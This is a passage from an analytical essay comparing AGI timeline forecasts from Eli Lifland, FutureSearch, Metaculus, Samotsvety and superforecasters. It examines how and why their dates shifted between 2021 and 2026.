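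Self-selection probably affected the superforecasters less than the experts. Of the 54 superforecasters Karger and colleagues invited, 38 (70%) finished, compared with 147 (3%) of the 4,866 experts they contacted, including the economists. The superforecasters were not a random sample, because they came through the institute's existing connections, but few of those invited could have stayed away for lack of interest in AI.

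### Eli Lifland's dates from 2021 to 2026

Lifland has the longest published series of dates of any Samotsvety member. He now works with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, at the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his median years and the reasons he remembers for them. The last row of the table below applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in April 2026.

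| Date of forecast | Median year | Lifland's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Thought people interested in AI were biased towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4, and perhaps Ajeya Cotra's earlier dates |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from his own model, and better RE-Bench scores |
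| April 2025 | 2031 | Two finished models that gave early dates for automated coding |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the models, among other things |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About 2033 | Faster progress in coding |

The 2021 and 2022 entries are for transformative AI. The recent ones are for what the group calls *top-expert-dominating AI*, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a demanding standard, so the change in definition probably did not make his dates earlier.

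His reasons support both explanations. In 2021 he accepted a version of the selection explanation and kept his dates late to allow for it. Benchmark results then persuaded him that his dates were too late, as the familiarity explanation would predict. But in mid-2024 he lowered his median by three years, at least partly because of the people he was spending time with. If their influence explains that whole change, it accounts for about a tenth of the shift from 2060 to 2031.

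In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Lifland's median for an *automated coder* from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a system could write all of a company's software and still be poor at law, management or deciding which research to pursue, so the 2030 date is not a forecast for AGI, though it is easy to misquote as one. In January 2026, Lifland expected AGI to come about three years after an automated coder.

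He and Kokotajlo gave several reasons for the earlier dates. METR had revised its tests, and new models were continuing the faster trend that began in 2024. Coding agents had also become much more useful in practice, and annualised revenue from Anthropic's Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to AI company researchers they respect, who kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research, though they noted that many other researchers disagree.

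In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates again. It had added two ways of forecasting when an automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates similar to those based on METR's tests. The forecasters chose the inputs by judgment, which makes the agreement less impressive. They tried to do this without seeing the results, but Lifland had seen the output of a simplified version before setting some of his inputs.

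The August forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown, for example. Earlier rounds were unclear about whether to assume this. Anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown would now give an earlier date without having learned anything new, so adding the August dates to the table would mix answers to different questions.

Lifland adjusts his models' results by hand, usually to make them later. In 2025 his model gave December 2028 for a *superhuman coder*, a somewhat stronger milestone than an automated coder, but he published 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Choosing the later date suggests that he did not simply want early dates. The model did contain mistakes, including a programming error that made its date about nine months too early. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

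### The professional forecasters who helped with *AI 2027*

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published their own medians for the arrival of a superhuman coder in *Timelines Forecast*, the timeline estimate for *AI 2027*. They also included a later median from three professional forecasters who study AI closely at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. They defined a superhuman coder as an AI agent that can do the coding for AI research at 30 times the speed of a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget.

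Nikola Jurkovic gave 2028, Lifland 2030 and FutureSearch 2033. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050 and FutureSearch's from 2027 to beyond 2050.

Both teams used the same method: they estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and then how long each remaining step would take. They roughly agreed on the RE-Bench date. FutureSearch's final date was later because it expected longer delays in the remaining steps, not because it knew less about the technology. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explains where it expected those delays. The table gives months of work at the 2024 pace of progress.

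| Remaining step | FutureSearch | Lifland and Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Working in very large codebases | 11 | 3 |
| Working without ready-made tests or feedback | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| Unforeseen difficulties | 14.7 | 4.3 |

The differences add up to about 39 months, enough to explain most of the gap between the teams' model results. Feedback mattered most, because real projects rarely provide it as quickly as benchmarks do. If a task takes a person six months, Schwarz doubts that developers could teach an AI to do it in much less time, because people would have to produce the training examples or check the results.

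These are judgments about steps that no AI had completed, so past trends were of limited help. The two teams had similar information but disagreed about how much difficulty remained. People who know AI well can therefore forecast different dates, although everyone involved expected a superhuman coder much sooner than most generalists expected AGI.

Events during 2025 seemed to favour FutureSearch's later date. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved towards that date during the year, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards earlier dates in early 2026. FutureSearch has an interest in reporting that others approached its forecast, but the AI Futures Project's dates show the same reversal.

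### Metaculus since 2022

The Metaculus crowd revised its dates in a similar way. Its median for the strong AGI question, which includes robotics, was 2040 when the XPT closed in October 2022. By February 2026 the median was 2033, with a 25% chance by 2029, according to 80,000 Hours. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before, so the median in early 2025 was about 2031. The median thus went from about six years away to about seven, even though a year had passed.

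Newcomers who already expected AGI soon could have pulled the median from 2040 towards 2033 even if no existing user had changed their forecast. Only 314 people had answered the strong question by October 2022, and nearly 2,000 have answered it since it opened, so at least five in six arrived after the XPT, when ChatGPT had made AI far more prominent. The later dates in 2025 are harder to explain this way, since sceptics would have had to start joining in large numbers.

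Top-ranked forecasters also pushed their dates back that year, so the shift in the crowd's median did not come only from casual users losing interest. Lifland, once in the site's top ten, moved from 2031 to 2035. Peter Wildeford, who came fourteenth in AI Digest's survey for 2025, also moved to a later date, according to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which compares successive forecasts from 15 people and groups.

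### A Samotsvety forecast with the wrong date

Samotsvety appears to have published no AGI forecast since January 2023, although two articles report that it updated its estimates in January 2026. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* says the update gives AGI a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041. TechBullion (2026) says eight of the group's forecasters updated their estimates, and contrasts the result with the 32% estimate from 2022.

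These details match Samotsvety's round of 21 January 2023, including the number of members, both average years and the comparison with the 32%. Eight people are very unlikely to have met again three years later and produced the same averages, and the group's page shows no such meeting. The 80,000 Hours review, which quotes Metaculus figures from February 2026, still gives 2023 as the date of Samotsvety's forecast. TechBullion also gets the 2023 survey of AI researchers wrong, giving their median year for HLMI as 2040 instead of 2047.

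Treating Samotsvety's 2023 forecast as its current view would suggest that three years of evidence hadn't moved the group while everyone else revised their dates. Readers might then conclude that the group had been right all along, or that it was too stubborn to learn. Nobody outside the group knows what its members as a whole now think. Lifland's views may not represent theirs, since he is only one member and has spent much of the time since then working full-time on AI with people who expect AGI soon.

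### Whether the early dates have been vindicated

Many different forecasters changed direction together, which is the strongest sign that they were all responding to the same news. FutureSearch found that most of the people it followed moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Wildeford, the Metaculus crowd and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Then everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The definitions are only roughly similar, and several of these people know each other, but friendship alone is unlikely to explain why an AI company head and an open forecasting site changed direction together.

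AI researchers outside the forecasting groups also moved their dates earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that their median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Even people who expected fast progress found 2026 surprising. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions from mid-January, including a forecast of how long a software task AI would be able to complete that year. By early March, that forecast already looked too low.

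Generalists can move toward an early forecast simply because both groups saw the same news, so the move doesn't by itself show that the early forecasters had special insight. Suppose a run of good results is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2070 as it is otherwise. A generalist who started at 13%, like the XPT superforecasters, should then rise to 31%, and a forecaster who started at 52%, like Samotsvety, should rise to 76%. The generalist is now closer to Samotsvety's old figure, but the gap between the two has grown from 39 percentage points to about 45.

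The good results count in favour of the forecaster who started at 52%, who had thought them more likely than the generalist did. The generalist's revision is only a response to those results, so it adds no further evidence. Giving the early forecasters credit for benchmark progress, and then again because superforecasters changed their dates, counts the same evidence twice.

Lifland has revised his forecast a great deal, which weakens the early forecasters' claim to special insight. In July 2022 he gave transformative AI about a 20% chance by 2036, and in January 2026 he gave AGI a 50% chance by January 2035, so his odds for the mid-2030s at least quadrupled. The superforecasters' odds for about 2050 rose less than threefold between the Bostrom question and LEAP. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but Lifland seems to have learned at least as much from the intervening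 years as the superforecasters did.

Lifland moved his dates earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. This also counts against the simple explanation that AI forecasting groups attract people who are biased towards early dates, because people with that bias should, on average, have to move their dates later. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because their current forecast should already include any change they expect. Five earlier revisions in a row suggest that Lifland was reacting too slowly to progress, and that his 2022 dates were too late by his own later standards.

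Kokotajlo's record seems to fit the selection explanation better. His median was already 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022, so working there cannot be why he first had an early date. By that December his median was 2027, where it stayed until early 2025. It moved to the end of 2030 by January 2026, then back to about mid-2029 in April. The gap between his forecast and Lifland's shrank from over 20 years in 2022 to about four, mostly because Lifland changed his. The two men now share an office, a model and much of the same evidence, so their closer agreement is not independent confirmation of Kokotajlo's view.

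The generalists have not closed the gap with Lifland in the same way, though both now expect AGI much sooner than they did. In 2022 his median was 2050, ten years before the superforecasters' date for advanced AI and 27 years before a straight line through their answers on Bostrom reaches 50%, in about 2077. In spring 2026 his median was about 2033, some 14 years before the superforecasters' conditional date of 2047 and about 21 years before their estimated overall median. His definition requires a more capable AI, while theirs adds conditions about cost, commercial availability and the panel's agreement.
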